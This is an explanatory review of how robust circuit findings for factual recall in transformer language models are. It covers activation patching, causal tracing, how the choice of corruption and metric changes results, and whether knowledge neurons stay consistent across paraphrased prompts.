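# How robust are circuit findings for factual recall in language models?

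## What a factual recall circuit is, and what robustness would mean

Factual recall is a language model's ability to complete a statement about the world from what it learned in training. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a competent model assigns a high probability to "Paris". Such a fact has a subject (France), a relation (capital of) and an object (Paris). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, have looked for the parts of a model that produce these completions. Such a search results in a circuit, which is a small set of components and the connections between them that the researchers claim produces a given behaviour.

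Researchers find each circuit in a particular model, using particular prompts and a particular method of measurement. A finding is robust to the extent that it still holds when any of these changes. How much must still hold depends on the original claim, and papers differ in what they mean when they report that a circuit "generalises".

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the OpenAI model used in much of the early work on recall, has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters.

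Each token position keeps its own vector throughout, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Leaving aside some normalisation, the vector h at position i after layer l is

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where a is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and m the contribution of its MLP block.

Only attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the vector. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In one influential view, the block acts as a memory in which the first matrix detects a pattern, for instance that the current token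 names France, and the second outputs information associated with it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

Two positions matter most for recall. One is the last subject token, which is "France" in the example. For a longer name such as "Space Needle", it is the token that completes "Needle". Because attention heads can't read from later positions, this is the earliest position where the model has the whole name available. The other is the final position, here "is", where the model makes its prediction. Anything the model computes about France at the subject token can reach the final position only through attention.

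Each component's input is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so we can draw the whole model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from one component to any later component that uses its output. A circuit is a subgraph, often a very small one.

### Activation patching

Finding information about Paris somewhere inside a model does not prove that the model uses it. Researchers test whether it does by intervening on the model. The standard intervention is activation patching, a three-run procedure in which they replace one component's activation (its numerical output) with its value from a different run and see how the prediction changes.

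1. In the clean run, the model processes "The capital of France is" and the researcher saves all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a prompt with the crucial information changed, such as "The capital of Italy is", and the researcher saves those activations as well.
3. In the patched run, the model processes one of the two prompts again, but the researcher overwrites a chosen activation with the value from the other run. The rest of the computation continues normally from there.

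A common measure of the effect is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer ("Paris") minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer ("Rome"). In an invented example, the difference is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. If inserting the clean output of one MLP block at the "France" position into the Italy run raises the difference to +2, that output carries much of the information that distinguishes France from Italy. The researcher then repeats the procedure for other components and positions.

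Denoising inserts clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising inserts corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why the two tests can identify different components. Suppose a component C produces the answer only when both A and B supply it with the right input. Restoring just one of them in a corrupted run doesn't restore the answer, because the other is still wrong, so denoising misses both. Corrupting either one in a clean run breaks the answer, so noising finds both. If instead either A or B is enough, noising one has no effect because the other still supplies the right input, while denoising either one restores the answer. Transformers contain both arrangements, the second in the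 form of backup heads that take over when another head fails.

Ablation, a related method, removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, replacing it with its average over many prompts, or swapping in a value from another prompt. Zero has no special meaning inside the network and can push it into states it never reaches in normal use. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that averaging and swapping also delete less than zeroing, because they remove what varies between prompts and leave what all the prompts share, such as the fact that the text is an English sentence.

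Patching is selective in the same way, which limits what any single experiment can establish. Patching with a France–Italy pair finds components whose activity depends on which country the prompt names. A component that raises the logits of all capital cities would do the same in both runs, so patching it would change nothing. A pair from Heimersheim and Nanda, "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the country of", keeps the subject fixed, so patching finds components that select which attribute to recall. Neither result is evidence about other kinds of prompts. A positive result also doesn't show that the component is the only one that could do the job. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) identifies this leap in the common step from "patching this set changes the behaviour" to "this set is the mechanism".

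### The account that later work tests

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, supplied the first half of the standard account. They took 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, with an average probability of 27.0% on the right token. For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens instead of switching to another subject. The noise was three times as large as the normal spread of such vectors, and they averaged over ten draws per prompt. The probability of the right token fell to 8.47%. They then restored the clean value of one internal state at a time and recorded how much of the lost probability came back. They called this noise-based form of denoising causal tracing.

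The total loss was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the single residual-stream state at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the loss. This strong effect in the middle of the network was the new finding. The states just before the prediction also had strong effects, as expected given how close they are to the output.

To find the components responsible, Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring single outputs had negligible effects, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the final position. They also held the MLP outputs at the last subject token to their corrupted values while restoring a state below them. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer recovered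 the answer, whereas restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. Holding attention fixed instead did not produce this pattern. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve stored properties of the subject as the model processes the end of its name, and that attention in higher layers carries the result to the final position.

Individual prompts can depart from the averages, and Meng and colleagues published some that do. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the end of the name. They also repeated the tracing on GPT-2 Medium and Large, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) and found the same general pattern, though the effects peaked at different layers. Because they added noise only to the subject, the experiment was designed to find components that depend on the subject's identity and had little chance of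 revealing how the model handles the relation.

To check the location, Meng and colleagues used a method named ROME to rewrite the weights of a single middle-layer MLP so that the model gave a new object for a subject. The edits worked well, but Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that editing layers other than those indicated by tracing could also change a fact. That discrepancy prompted Geva, Bastings and colleagues to examine how information flows during recall, rather than where it is stored, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They studied about 1,200 correctly completed prompts for each of two models, the 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, and described three steps in recall.

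In the first step, early MLP blocks enrich the vector at the last subject token with many attributes of the subject. Geva and colleagues measured this by converting the vector into a ranking of vocabulary tokens and calculating what share of the top 50 belonged to a set of words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing the outputs of early MLP blocks over ten consecutive layers lowered it by about 88% on average, while zeroing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%.

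In the second step, information about the relation moves to the final position. The experiment used attention knockout to stop the final position from attending to chosen earlier positions, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the tokens outside the subject, which express the relation, cut the probability of the answer by 35–45%. Blocking the subject tokens cut it by up to 60%, but at later layers. This order held whether the relation came before or after the subject in the sentence.

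In the third step, extraction, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation information already at the final position to extract the one attribute the prompt requires. In 68.2% of prompts for GPT-2, at least one layer's attention output to the final position, converted into a ranking of tokens, had the model's eventual answer at the top. The figure for MLP outputs was 31.3%. When the final position could not attend to the subject, the attention figure dropped to 30.2%. The heads did more than copy a ready answer, because the right attribute ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector.

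The two accounts agree that the last subject token is important and that MLPs play a large role there. They differ on depth and storage. Geva and colleagues place much of the enrichment in earlier layers, and they also found attention heads whose weights link subjects directly to attributes. Such heads accounted for 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. Part of the evidence relies on converting mid-network vectors into vocabulary tokens, which Geva and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation, and a poorer one in early layers. Both studies had to intervene on several layers together for their main results on MLPs and attention, so they support claims about ranges of layers far better than claims about any one layer.

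GPT-2 and GPT-J are old models, and later work has kept the account but qualified it. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models but that early attention is more important in the Qwen family. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found that for most of the facts they examined, at least one alternative set of layers could produce the answer.

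### Scoring a circuit and comparing two

Two numbers recur in the evidence on robustness. The first is faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that a circuit reproduces when researchers patch or ablate everything outside it. Miller and colleagues give the common version for logit differences:

faithfulness = logit difference with only the circuit intact ÷ logit difference of the full model

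If the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 for Paris over Rome and the circuit alone has 3.4, faithfulness is 85%. Some researchers first subtract the score that remains when they ablate every component, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does. If that score is 1.0, the circuit's faithfulness is (3.4 − 1.0) ÷ (4.0 − 1.0), or 80%.

A higher score is not always better. A circuit can score above 100%, outperforming the model it is supposed to describe, if it leaves out components that push against the right answer. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore treats finding the parts that support good performance and matching the full model's behaviour as separate aims. It also averages over circuits of several sizes, so that a researcher's choice of cut-off does not determine the outcome of the comparison.

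The Jaccard index measures how far two circuits overlap. It divides the number of edges they share by the number found in either. If two circuits of 10 edges each share 5, they contain 15 different edges in total, so the index is 5/15, or 0.33, even though half of each circuit is also in the other. Differences in size also lower the index. A circuit of 10 edges that lies wholly inside one of 40 scores only 0.25.

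Two random circuits overlap very little because a model has so many edges to choose from. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) puts the expected overlap index for two random circuits of 200 edges at 0.0031 in its setting. A score of 0.1 can therefore be far above chance even when most of each circuit's edges are absent from the other.

### Three claims behind "the circuit generalises"

The most literal claim of robustness is that the same components matter across prompts and models. If certain MLP blocks at the "France" position carry the answer to "The capital of France is", they should also carry it when the prompt reads "France's capital city is". Within one model, researchers can check this by comparing lists of components or computing a Jaccard index. Layer 15 of a 48-layer model has no exact counterpart in a 28-layer model, so comparisons between models have to use types of component and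 relative depth.

A looser claim is that the same sequence of steps occurs, perhaps in other components. The clearest example comes from a task other than factual recall, indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed this behaviour in Pythia, a family of models released with copies saved throughout training. At the end of training, the smallest Pythia model that learned the task did it in three steps. Some heads detected the repeated name, others used that signal to steer attention away from it, and a last group, the name-mover heads, copied the remaining name to the output.

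In that model, which has 160 million parameters, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training. At about 30 billion it abruptly stopped acting as one, and other heads took over. Tigges and colleagues also measured how much of each step's effect came through the expected types of head. These shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output, and they didn't shift dramatically as individual heads changed roles. So someone comparing components before and after the change would have concluded that the circuit was unstable, even though the procedure stayed the same. Tigges and colleagues caution that the results may differ for harder tasks, which allow more ways of reaching the answer.

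The claim about steps is more informative when the steps are described more specifically. In any transformer, information about the subject has to reach the final position through attention, so finding this in a new model confirms very little. Geva and colleagues make more specific claims that could turn out false, namely that MLPs rather than attention do most of the enrichment, that it happens early, and that relation information arrives before subject information.

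The remaining claim, about function, is that a circuit found on one set of prompts should still work on another. In a transfer test, a researcher might find a circuit using prompts like "The capital of France is", then measure its faithfulness on reworded prompts without changing its edges. The test applies within a single model, since the edges belong to that model. A circuit can pass even when the overlap between circuits is poor. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, though their task was copying token sequences, again not factual recall.

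A circuit can also contain nearly all the right components but lack a connection on which the rest depend. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports an extreme case on the IOI task. A circuit found by an automated method that estimates the importance of each edge had 0% faithfulness, even though it contained at least 90% of the nodes in the circuit that researchers had worked out by hand.

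## How the choice of corruption and metric changes which components look important

Meng and colleagues found their peak in the middle-layer MLPs using noise as the corruption, the probability of the right answer as the metric, and windows of ten layers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, reran the experiment with other settings and found that this changed the size of the peak and even which token position seemed most important.

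### Noise or another subject

Noise can corrupt any prompt without a second fact, but researchers must judge how much to add. Meng and colleagues set it to three times the standard deviation of the token vectors because noise of one standard deviation barely lowered the answer's probability, leaving too small a drop to trace. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model can still complete the prompt correctly when the noise is only slightly weaker than three standard deviations.

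Token replacement swaps the subject for another of the same kind, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" becomes "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". The model then processes an ordinary sentence, and Kyoto serves as a definite wrong answer to compare with Paris. Suitable pairs are difficult to find because the two subjects need different answers but the same number of tokens, so that the positions line up.

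Meng and colleagues tested whether their results were fragile, but all of these tests used some form of noise. When they also corrupted the token after the subject, the pattern stayed substantially the same, with somewhat smaller effects. They also tried uniform noise and noise that matched the mean and covariance of real token vectors. Both gave smaller effects that were still large enough to trace.

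Zhang and Nanda compared noise with replacement on 145 pairs of prompts built from Meng and colleagues' datasets, using each prompt in a pair once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. GPT-2 XL gave the right token an average probability of 49.0%. They then restored MLP outputs at the last subject token, five adjacent layers at a time. The effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16 under noise, but under replacement the peak did not stand out, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak was 2 to 5 times as high under noise as under replacement. The effect was also more concentrated under noise in GPT-2 Large.

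Their explanation is that noise produces vectors the model never received in training, so later components may get unusual inputs and stop working normally. If so, restoring a block of clean MLP outputs could help partly by supplying the fact and partly by repairing damage caused by the noise.

The direct evidence for this explanation comes from the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, not from factual recall. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the name-mover heads normally direct an average of 0.58 of their attention to "Mary". When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads attended to "John" instead, in the same way. When they added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the earlier heads that steer the name movers recovered the whole logit difference under replacement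 (a score of 1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half under noise (0.49). Noise also made one first-layer head look harmful, although earlier work had shown that it helps with the task by signalling the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory.

On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacement gave a sharper concentration than noise, by a factor of up to four, and on multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. Because noise does not always exaggerate the concentration, readers cannot apply a standard correction to older results.

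Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage that any such intervention can do: deletion, which removes information the model needs, and spoofing, which inserts false or contradictory information that can push the model towards a different answer or into an incoherent state. Only deletion reflects the importance of what the researcher removed. To reduce spoofing, they replaced the subject's vectors with a single constant for all prompts, trained to cause as little extra damage as possible. In GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, while the constant lowered it to 8.7%. Noise leaves some information behind because the noised vector still depends on the original one.

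Some effects were sharper with the constant than with noise. Restoring attention in layers 30–34 at the final position recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while the highest value under noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, which probably matter little at that position, the average was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. This doesn't contradict Zhang and Nanda, who studied MLPs at the last subject token, but it does mean that noise can make effects look either more or less sharp than they are.

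Noise and replacement also remove different information, even if noise does no harm to the rest of the model. When noise is added to "Eiffel Tower", the model may no longer represent the subject as a landmark, whereas it still does when the name is replaced with "Kinkakuji Temple". Noise may therefore reveal components that respond to landmarks in general, which patching between two landmarks misses. Some of the gap between the methods may reflect this difference rather than damage from noise, but probably not all of it, since the peak in GPT-2 XL was also much clearer under noise when Zhang and Nanda measured logit difference, which cancels the effect of any component that raises both answers equally.

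### Probability, logit difference and KL divergence

Suppose a corrupted run gives "Paris" a logit of 1, "Rome" a logit of 1 and "the" a logit of 3, and ignore all other tokens. To obtain the probability of Paris, the model takes the exponential of each logit and divides the one for Paris by the total:

P(Paris) = e¹ ÷ (e¹ + e¹ + e³) = 2.72 ÷ 25.52 = 0.11

Now suppose that restoring component A adds 2 to both cities' scores, while restoring component B adds 2 to Paris's score only. Both effects are present in the clean run.

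| Restored | Logits (Paris, Rome, "the") | P(Paris) | Logit difference (Paris − Rome) | KL divergence from the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 1, 3 | 0.11 | 0 | 1.36 |
| A | 3, 3, 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.43 |
| B | 3, 1, 3 | 0.47 | 2 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 5, 3, 3 | 0.79 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose a model answers "Paris" using two components, where A promotes all cities equally and B selects Paris among them. A study that measures the logit difference between Paris and another city will miss A. A study that measures the probability of "Paris" will find both components but can't tell their roles apart. Some attention heads do promote a whole category of answers, as A does.

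The last column uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's predictions for all tokens with those of the clean run:

KL = Σ P_clean(t) × ln(P_clean(t) ÷ P(t))

The sum runs over every token t, and the result is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical. A and B both bring the predictions closer to the clean run, so both lower the divergence. KL divergence is useful when the aim is to account for everything the model predicts. Its disadvantage, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, is that it also registers changes unrelated to the fact under study.

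The table also shows why Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most when metrics disagree. B adds 2 to the logit difference whether or not A is present, but it raises the probability of Paris by 0.36 without A and by 0.45 with it. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logits depend almost linearly on that sum, so a component's effect on a logit difference is fairly stable, while its effect on probability varies with the other components' outputs. They point out that the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

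The choice of metric can change where a fact appears to be located. Heimersheim and Nanda patched GPT-2 Medium on "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" and plotted several metrics for the same experiment. The rank of the right answer improved sharply near layer 15, as its logit overtook those of the last few competing tokens. Its probability rose sharply near layer 17, where the logit difference rose only modestly, and then flattened out because the answer was already the top prediction. A researcher looking for the decisive layer could have named either, depending on which metric they used.

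The effect on token positions is more serious for the standard account of recall. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of restoring MLP outputs over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens. Under replacement, the ratio was 4.33 with probability as the metric but 1.22 with logit difference. Under noise, it was 1.74 with probability and 0.77 with logit difference, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect in the latter case. In GPT-J, too, the last subject token stood out more with probability than with logit difference. The last subject token has an effect in every setting, but how far it stands out depends considerably on the metric.

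Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that push against the right answer, as two heads in the IOI circuit do. Under replacement, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant a drop of at least 0.027. They missed one of the two heads because it lowered the probability by only 0.022. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005 and neither head was detectable. They detected both heads with logit difference, which can fall below zero.

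Metrics that divide by a probability can exaggerate differences between layers. Zhang and Nanda tested a metric from earlier work on arithmetic that divides by the probability of the right answer in the corrupted run. When they corrupted prompts by replacing tokens, this probability was usually tiny, so small differences between layers turned into an extremely pronounced peak.

Logit difference can also mislead, because it can rise even when a patch does nothing to raise the correct answer's logit. In a corrupted run about the Colosseum, the model strongly favours Rome. A patch that merely disrupts the model will tend to flatten its predictions, which lowers Rome's logit. If Rome's logit falls from 4 to 1 while Paris's stays at 0, the difference rises from −4 to −1. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately.

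Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) made this check in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. They studied mixture-of-experts models, which replace each large MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. In a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, restoring one expert's contribution raised the logit difference by 0.463 on average. Most of this (0.394) came from a higher logit for the right answer, and the rest (0.069) from a lower logit for the wrong one. The probability of the right answer rose in 67.2% of cases, but the gain was too small to ever make it the model's top prediction.

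The choice of wrong answer also affects which components look important. One prompt in that study is "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", with Milan as the wrong answer. A component that favours American states in general would raise the logit difference between Virginia and Milan. If the wrong answer were Ohio, the same component would not change the difference. Logit difference only controls for what the two chosen answers have in common. Lu and colleagues list their use of a single wrong answer as a limitation.

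Some researchers report probability alongside logits for this reason. *Beyond Patching* (2026), a paper on circuit discovery, also reports the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one in tasks where raw logits can mislead, for example when neighbouring tokens in the vocabulary take up much of the probability. This difference lies between −1 and 1, which makes prompts easier to compare, but it does not reliably cancel the effect of category components. In the table above, adding A alone leaves the probability difference at zero, but adding A when B is already present raises it from 0.40 to 0.68.

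### One layer or a window

Meng and colleagues' strongest MLP result at the last subject token is labeled "layer 17", but it comes from restoring layers 13 to 22 together, about a fifth of the network. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used a window of five layers by default.

Restoring a window of MLP layers together can distort the results, because the effect is often larger than the sum of the layers' separate effects. Zhang and Nanda restored each layer separately, summed the effects over the same window, and found that joint restoration typically exceeded the sum by at least 20% across settings. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the original settings, its peak was 1.40 times as high as the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers produced a fairly weak peak around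 layer 15.

Restoring a window of several layers may produce a taller peak than restoring one layer for two reasons. When a researcher restores only one layer, the next layer still reads corrupted information from elsewhere and adds its own corrupted output. Restoring several layers together blocks much of this. The layers may also jointly perform a computation that none of them can do alone. The window result alone doesn't show which explanation is right. If the peak comes from blocking corruption, it is weak evidence of where the model stores or retrieves a fact, whereas a peak from joint computation is informative, but only about the group of layers.

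Using windows also means assuming that neighbouring layers work together. Li and Janson used their constant instead of noise and found that attention layers 30, 32 and 34 in GPT-2 XL each recovered more than 8% of the lost probability on their own at the final position, far more than the other attention layers. With a window from 30 to 34, layers 31 and 33 would have seemed important too. Their result suggests that weak single-layer effects may partly result from the corruption method, at least for attention.

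### What researchers recommend and what they do

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens wherever suitable pairs exist, and using noise when tokens can't be aligned or there is no comparable subject. They prefer logit difference to probability, and consider KL divergence reasonable for finding circuits. They suggest patching single layers first, and trying windows of layers only if the single-layer effects are small. They also suggest varying which tokens to corrupt. In IOI, corrupting the second mention of the repeated name missed at least two of the three name-mover heads, while corrupting the first mention and the other name found all three with almost every combination of method and metric. These recommendations are based on denoising experiments in models of up to 6 billion parameters. Noising can give different results, especially where a model has backup components.

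Heimersheim and Nanda make similar recommendations but place more emphasis on using several metrics. Computing another metric takes little extra compute once the model has run, and agreement between metrics is stronger evidence than any one of them. They advise small changes to the prompt when searching for components, because these narrow down what each component responds to. They advise a wide range of prompts when confirming a circuit, to vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. A continuous metric is important during the search, when many components may each contribute a little. An all-or-nothing measure such as accuracy can hide these contributions, or attribute the whole effect to whichever component happens to change the answer. Accuracy is more useful during confirmation, for checking whether the circuit gets the answer right.

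They wrote in 2024 that noise had not been used much recently. In studies of recall, it is still common:

- Choe and colleagues added noise of three standard deviations to the subject, measured probability and restored one layer at a time.
- *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the same level of noise in four models and restored windows of layers.
- *PRISM Edit* (2026), which deals with facts that change over time, added noise to a chosen group of tokens in order to separate the role of the subject from that of the date, and restored one activation at a time.
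- Lu and colleagues combined noise with logit difference and restored the output of a single block at the final position.

Noise is also used outside factual recall. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models evaluate sources, used noise of three standard deviations, averaged over ten draws, and restored one layer at a time. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool that introduces interpretability to non-experts, instead explains patching with a replacement example, using the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Researchers probably choose noise partly because it doesn't require them to build matched pairs.

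The choice of metric is changing more. Besides Lu and colleagues, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, uses a logit-scale measure for patching because probability gave a noisy signal when the model was already suppressing the right answer. It still uses probability to describe the final output, where a fixed scale is easier to interpret.

Studies also differ in how they scale an effect. Meng and colleagues reported the recovered probability in percentage points, as did Choe and colleagues in their restoration experiment. Hase and colleagues divided it by the probability the noise had removed. A recovery of 10 points is half of a 20-point loss but an eighth of an 80-point loss. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* uses fractions because the loss varied widely between its models. Researchers can still use percentage points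 to compare attention with MLPs within one model, but a higher peak in one model than in another may only mean that the noise removed more probability there.

Many of these studies use noise, so their agreement about where recall happens is weaker evidence than it would be if their methods varied. If noise inflates the effect of MLPs at the last subject token, it could do so in all of them. Evidence from a different kind of method helps more. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found an early MLP-dominated site at the last subject token in all four models it tested. It also found this site with a gradient-based method and by knocking out MLPs, neither of which relies on restoring states in a noised run.

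### Which disagreements are errors

Some of these disagreements have a right answer. A head that lowers the logit of the correct name does so whether or not the metric can detect it, so a probability-based study that reports no such head is mistaken. The first-layer IOI head that looked harmful under noise is a similar case, because other evidence shows what it does in normal use. It is also a misinterpretation to attribute the effect of a ten-layer window to its central layer, or to treat a higher logit difference as evidence for Paris when only the logit for Rome has changed.

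The metrics disagree about component A for a different reason. Restoring A makes "Paris" more likely, which raises its probability, but doesn't favor Paris over Rome, so the logit difference between the two cities doesn't change. Neither result is wrong. A researcher who wants to know why the model names a city at all can still use logits by comparing "Paris" with "the". That difference is −2 before restoration, and restoring either A or B brings it to 0. The two ways of corrupting IOI prompts are also suited to different questions, because each changes different information about the names.

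The gap between noise and replacement at the middle MLPs may be partly a difference between questions, because noise removes extra information, and partly an error, because later components may malfunction. Zhang and Nanda could show such malfunctions in IOI because earlier work had established what the heads there normally do. The heads that extract facts would need the same check in noised recall prompts. Without it, the noise results are reasonable evidence that middle-layer MLPs at the subject contribute to recall, but the height of the peak is a poor guide to how much they contribute.

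## Whether the same fact uses the same components when the prompt is reworded

Even when the corruption and the metric are fixed, a finding from one prompt may not hold for another that expresses the same fact. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this for single neurons and, for many facts, found largely different neurons when the prompt was reworded.

### Knowledge neurons across paraphrases

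A neuron here is one of the numbers that an MLP block computes between its two matrices, and a knowledge neuron is one that contributes strongly to the right answer. Chen and colleagues found them with a method that Dai and colleagues had published in 2022. It takes the neuron's normal activation w, sets the neuron to zero and raises it back to w in 20 equal steps. At each step it calculates the gradient g, the rate at which the probability of the right answer changes with the neuron's activation. The neuron's score is its activation times the average gradient:

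score = w × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₂₀) ÷ 20

With enough steps, the score equals the drop in probability that would result if the researcher set the neuron to zero. The score is therefore a form of zero ablation with probability as the metric, and it has the weaknesses of both. Neurons that score above a threshold count as knowledge neurons for that prompt. Chen and colleagues also used two variants. One masks the prompt a word at a time, and the other starts from the neuron's value on a meaningless sentence instead of zero.

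They applied all three methods to GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b, using 27,610 facts from ParaRel, a dataset with about nine templates for each relation. For each fact, they then calculated a consistency score:

consistency = neurons found for at least two phrasings ÷ neurons found for any phrasing

Suppose three phrasings give the neuron lists {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, e, f}. Two of the six different neurons (a and b) appear in more than one list, so the score is 2/6, or 0.33. A stricter version, which counts only neurons found for every phrasing, would give 1/6.

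Chen and colleagues called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a fixed cut-off of 0.1. They also tried Otsu's method, which chooses the cut-off that best separates the scores into two groups.

| Model | Inconsistent by each method alone (cut-off 0.1) | Inconsistent by all three methods (cut-off 0.1) | Inconsistent by all three methods (Otsu) | Average score of consistent facts (cut-off 0.1) |
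|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44–47% | 42% | 53% | 0.21–0.25 |
| LLaMA2-7b | 60–61% | 55% | 70% | 0.20–0.21 |
| LLaMA3-8b | 82–85% | 77% | 70% | 0.16–0.19 |

The label "consistent" overstates how much the neurons overlap between phrasings. In LLaMA3-8b, more than 80% of the neurons found for a typical consistent fact appeared for only one phrasing. It is also unclear whether LLaMA3-8b is less consistent than LLaMA2-7b, since the difference disappears under Otsu's cut-offs. Chen and colleagues report a highly significant difference in score between the consistent and inconsistent groups, but they had sorted the facts into those groups by that same score, so a difference was bound to appear.

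### How much of the inconsistency is measurement error

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that errors in locating neurons lower the overlap. They allowed for this by counting neurons found for any two phrasings, rather than for every phrasing, and by comparing three methods. In GPT-2, all three methods called 42% of facts inconsistent, compared with the roughly 10% expected if each had labelled facts at random at its own rate. But the methods are versions of the same calculation, so they could share errors.

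One likely source of error is the score threshold for including a neuron. Suppose the threshold is 0.20, and a neuron scores 0.21 for one phrasing and 0.19 for another. The neuron contributes almost the same amount in both cases but counts as a disagreement. If many neurons score near the threshold, two very similar sets of scores can produce lists with little overlap. Researchers face the same problem with edges when they compare automatically discovered circuits across templates.

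Repeating the measurement wouldn't reveal this kind of error, because the calculation always gives the same list for the same prompt. A better control would keep the prompt fixed and slightly change settings that shouldn't matter, such as the number of steps or the threshold. The consistency score over the resulting lists would show how much overlap to expect when the underlying neurons are the same. If that score were only about 0.2 in LLaMA3-8b, the facts in the consistent group would already score close to the maximum.

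Another useful control would compare different facts in the same template. If "The capital of France is" shared more neurons with "The capital of Italy is" than with "France's capital city is", the method would be finding neurons that depend more on the wording than on the fact.

Without such controls, the best evidence for a real difference is an erasure test, because it doesn't depend on comparing lists of neurons. Chen and colleagues located neurons using one phrasing, set their MLP weights to zero and checked whether the model could still answer. In LLaMA3-8b, erasing the neurons for an inconsistent fact removed the right answer in 34% of cases for the original phrasing but 4% for the other phrasings. For consistent facts, the figures were 28% and 30%. GPT-2 showed the same pattern, with 50% and 9% for inconsistent facts and 55% and 47% for consistent ones.

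The lists for inconsistent facts must contain more than errors, because erasing those neurons harms the original phrasing much more than the others. Some gap is expected, since the method selects neurons for their effect on the original phrasing, but it selects them the same way for consistent facts, where the gap is small or absent. These neurons also account for little of recall. In LLaMA3-8b, about two thirds of answers survived the erasure even in the original phrasing, which fits the redundancy that Hochman and colleagues found.

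From these results, Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons for an inconsistent fact belong to the query rather than the fact, and that attention selects the right ones for each query. In support, they found that weakening attention to the positions that received the most of it lowered the activation of the neurons for the current phrasing but hardly changed the activation of those for other phrasings.

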